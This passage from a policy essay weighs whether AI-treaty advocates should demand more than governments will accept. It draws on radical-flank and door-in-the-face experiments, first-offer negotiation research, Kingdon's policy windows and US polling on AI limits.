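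Other differences make AI easier to inspect than missiles. The location of a mobile missile is a vital secret, because an enemy who knows it can destroy the missile first. Large data centres can't move, and satellites can already see them, so a register of the largest sites would give an attacker little new information. Chips also come from far fewer suppliers than the metals and machine tools used to make missiles. It is easier to have a computer check another computer's work and give a one-word answer than to test a physical weapon without revealing how it is made. If developers keep proper records, inspectors can also examine a training run months after it ended.

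A warhead design can stay useful to an enemy for decades, while a leading AI model is usually surpassed within a year, so a leaked model should do less harm. But if the United States leads China by only about seven months, a single stolen model could erase that lead.

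## Whether asking for more than states will accept helps or harms

The advice to ask for less assumes that a rejected proposal achieves nothing or does damage. Leicht and his critic disagreed about this, but neither offered evidence.

A rejected proposal could help by making a smaller one look reasonable, by giving governments a text ready to use after a crisis, or by showing officials that strict limits have more support than they thought. It could also make everyone who worries about AI look extreme, anger the people it is meant to persuade, or draw attention away from a smaller measure that needed it. Researchers have tested some of these effects, mostly on students and members of the public, so the results are a better guide to voters' reactions than to governments'.

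### Radical demands and radical tactics

Sociologists call the more extreme groups in a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether these groups help or hurt their moderate allies. Past campaigns are hard to interpret because a group may turn radical in response to the moderates' success. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people.

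In the first experiment, 1,116 participants read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on factory farms, and others that it wanted to end all use of animals. Depending on the version, its members held peaceful demonstrations or did things like dousing meat trucks with blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it. The second experiment did the same with 1,656 people and the climate movement, where the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year.

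| The first group | Support for the moderate group, animal rights (out of 7) | Support for the moderate group, climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics slightly raised support for the moderates in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims had no statistically significant effect on that support in either experiment.

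People who publish a draft treaty have a radical aim and peaceful tactics, so the second row is the closest to their case. It provides little evidence that demanding a halt either makes transparency rules look moderate or discredits the people asking for those rules. The radical aim did reduce support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, that support was 2.53 out of 7, compared with 4.46 when the group's aim was moderate.

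Participants read about both groups within minutes, which probably made the contrast between them stronger than it would be in ordinary life. Also, nobody told participants that the two groups were really the same, a claim that opponents of AI regulation have good reason to make.

The evidence on radical tactics is mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented newspaper articles to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it only lowered support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics, including inflammatory rhetoric as well as blocking traffic and damaging property, reduced support for the cause itself. A campaigner who calls AI developers murderers may therefore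 risk losing support in a way that someone who calmly asks for a treaty does not.

### Refusing a large request, then agreeing to a small one

Fundraisers sometimes ask for more than they expect to get, and then for what they want. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students at Arizona State University to take young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. They first asked some students to volunteer every week for two years at a juvenile detention centre, which the students refused. Half of these students then agreed to the trip, compared with about one in six of those who heard only the smaller request.

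The original experiment had only 72 participants. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) reports a replication in Germany that found similar rates of agreement. According to SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, the researchers approached 410 people on the University of Cologne's campus.

Across many studies the effect is much smaller. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and people agreeing to the request, based on 89 comparisons, and 0.08 between using it and people doing what was asked, based on 53. If half of all the people asked agreed, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that about 57% agreed after refusing a larger request and 43% agreed without one. If half did what was asked, a correlation of 0.08 would mean a gap of about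 eight percentage points.

The technique can also backfire. *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (University of Texas at Austin, 2013) describes three experiments with 710 participants, in which people who tended to think abstractly were less likely than concrete thinkers to grant a small request after refusing an extreme one. Most people in both groups agreed when the researchers made only the small request.

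The usual explanation is that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return. That makes the finding hard to apply to AI campaigns. In another of the 1975 experiments, the effect disappeared when a different person made the second request. If MIRI asks for a halt and another organisation asks for incident reports, neither has conceded anything. An older review, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that the technique worked only when the second request came soon after the first. Governments usually take months or years to consider a treaty.

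The same review covered the reverse technique, asking for a small favour first and a larger one later. The effect was about as weak (a correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.15), but it did not depend on the delay between requests, which favours starting with small steps. However, it did depend on whether people received an incentive for the first favour, and governments normally expect something in return for a concession. These experiments are therefore a poor basis for choosing between starting large and starting small.

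### First offers in negotiations

Research on bargaining is closer to diplomacy because both sides can walk away. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants in total. In the studies that compared ambitious first offers with moderate ones, the ambitious offers won better terms by 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect. That figure covers only negotiations that ended in a deal, and it may be inflated because journals tend to publish positive results. After correcting for this publication bias, the researchers could no longer be confident that ambitious offers brought any gain.

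The evidence of harm was more robust. Ambitious offers caused more negotiations to fail, by 0.42 standard deviations. If one negotiation in five fails after a moderate offer, roughly one in three would fail after an ambitious one. People who received ambitious offers were also less satisfied, by 0.40 standard deviations. In two further experiments with 2,121 Americans, Petrowsky and colleagues traced both effects mainly to anger.

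Bold first offers had smaller effects, good and bad, when the parties negotiated over several issues. An AI agreement would probably cover chips, inspections and trade together, so the opening demand might matter less than it does in haggling over a price. But the evidence about failed talks comes from only seven studies, all of single-issue negotiations.

Nearly all the results came from laboratories, classrooms or written scenarios, and most involved people who would never meet again. The United States and China will have to deal with each other for decades, so resentment could do them more harm. Max Bazerman, a negotiation researcher quoted in the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, suspects that participants in studies want a deal more than real negotiators do. If so, bold offers may be riskier in real talks than in these studies.

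First offers matter only when both sides would accept some deal. If a buyer will pay at most $25 million for a factory and the seller will not take less than $30 million, no opening price can lead to a sale. The 1946 talks on the Baruch Plan probably also had no deal that both sides would accept.

### Kingdon's policy windows

Some proposals succeed long after officials first ignore them. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people in and around the US government about health and transport policy. He described three streams that run largely independently:

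- Officials notice problems, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic.
- Specialists work on proposals, whether or not anyone in power wants them.
- Politics changes through elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups.

A *policy window* opens when a problem becomes urgent or politics shifts. Policy is most likely to change if somebody then connects a ready proposal to the problem. In one of Kingdon's examples, supporters of public transport presented much the same solution first as a cure for traffic jams, then for pollution, and later for the energy shortage.

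Windows for political agreement close quickly. Officials may feel they have done enough, the public may lose interest, or a sympathetic minister may leave. Specialists usually need years to work out a proposal, so anyone who waits for a window to open before starting is likely to be too late. This is a good reason to draft an AI treaty that governments currently refuse. The draft partial test ban treaty that the Soviet Union rejected in 1962 was useful a year later because it was already written.

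Kingdon also thought that advocates have to "soften up" officials and the public, getting them used to an idea through years of speeches, papers and failed bills. That favours proposing a treaty openly before governments will accept it, whereas advocates could have a text ready without campaigning for it.

Kingdon's account also partly supports the refusal objection. He found that specialists tend to drop proposals that look unworkable, conflict with their values or seem unlikely to win over politicians and the public. An open policy window also attracts more ideas than officials have time for, so a long treaty could crowd out a smaller measure they might have adopted. Nobody has measured how often this happens with AI proposals.

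Kingdon studied domestic policy in one country, but an AI treaty needs policy windows to be open in Washington and Beijing at the same time. If each government were receptive one year in ten, independently of the other, both would be receptive in the same year only once a century on average. An AI accident that frightened both governments could open both windows at once, while a new American president would directly open only the one in Washington.

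### American opinion on limits to AI

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but fewer want it to stop. In September 2026, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference for slowing over stopping.

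Other polls seem to show much more support for a ban. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds support the Sanders–Casar bill.

Part of the difference probably comes from the alternatives that pollsters offer. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The ban in these questions would cover systems more powerful than today's and last until research proved them safe.

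| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The same ban won easily against doing nothing and lost heavily to mandatory standards. This supports Leicht's view that moderate measures are more popular than a pause. It also suggests that politicians who offer no rules are further from public opinion than people who want a ban. The survey did not test whether hearing about a ban makes standards more attractive, so it cannot show that demanding a ban helps the case for standards.

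Few polls have asked about AI treaties. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to asking about an oversight body. It surveyed 1,202 adults after showing them arguments on both sides. Most found the counterarguments convincing, but 74% still favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% the year before. People may feel differently about a limit that also affects medicine and office work.

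In May 2026, Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 77% supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China and 9% opposed it. But the question included the claim that he could "force them to agree to American rules", and China is unlikely to accept such a deal. Neither survey included a question about Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

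Koonin expects voters to resist any lasting halt because they want AI's benefits. Now, 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Most voters would accept stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). But people give up nothing by answering a poll, and Koonin's prediction is about how they would feel after years without better models.

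Polls can also show officials that they have underestimated public support. An ambitious demand might similarly reveal support among their colleagues. The members of Congress who praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book only in private may each have thought that few colleagues agreed, and a public call signed by some of them could have shown otherwise. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it happens with AI.

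Nearly all of this evidence is American. Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI are sparse in most countries outside the United States and Britain. Even a good poll in China would be weaker evidence of what its government might do, since Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections.

### Who is asking

Researchers have the least reason to limit their proposals to what governments will accept. They are not negotiating with anyone, so an ambitious paper is unlikely to cause talks to break down, and Kingdon's account suggests that their work may become useful years later. Finke, for example, could work out how a treaty should end without first finding a government that wanted one. But researchers have limited time, which is a reason to follow Leicht's advice and write texts that officials can adopt in parts.

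A campaigner needs public support, so has to care more about how a demand sounds. In the experiments, radical aims did not hurt the moderates, but they greatly reduced support for the radical group. A campaign that wants a halt may therefore do better to present it as temporary and conditional on safety, if that is what its members believe. It should also be careful about its tactics. Other organisations can ask for standards at the same time, and they need not attack the campaign to look reasonable.

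Research on first offers fits the diplomat's position best, though still loosely. Opening with a strong demand may win better terms, but it makes failure and resentment more likely, so the diplomat needs a prepared fallback and permission to use it. The diplomat should also find out whether the government at home would accept the same terms itself, since Washington reduced its own demand for inspections in 1987.

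The head of a powerful government has something to trade, as Reagan did in 1981. An American president could offer to limit American training runs or relax export controls if China accepted inspections. By making a sincere offer, the president would find out whether China's refusal depends on America's, which neither a poll nor an adviser can establish. The president's own unwillingness is not a good reason to offer less, though good ones exist, such as doubt that the Senate would approve the treaty or that the next president would keep it.
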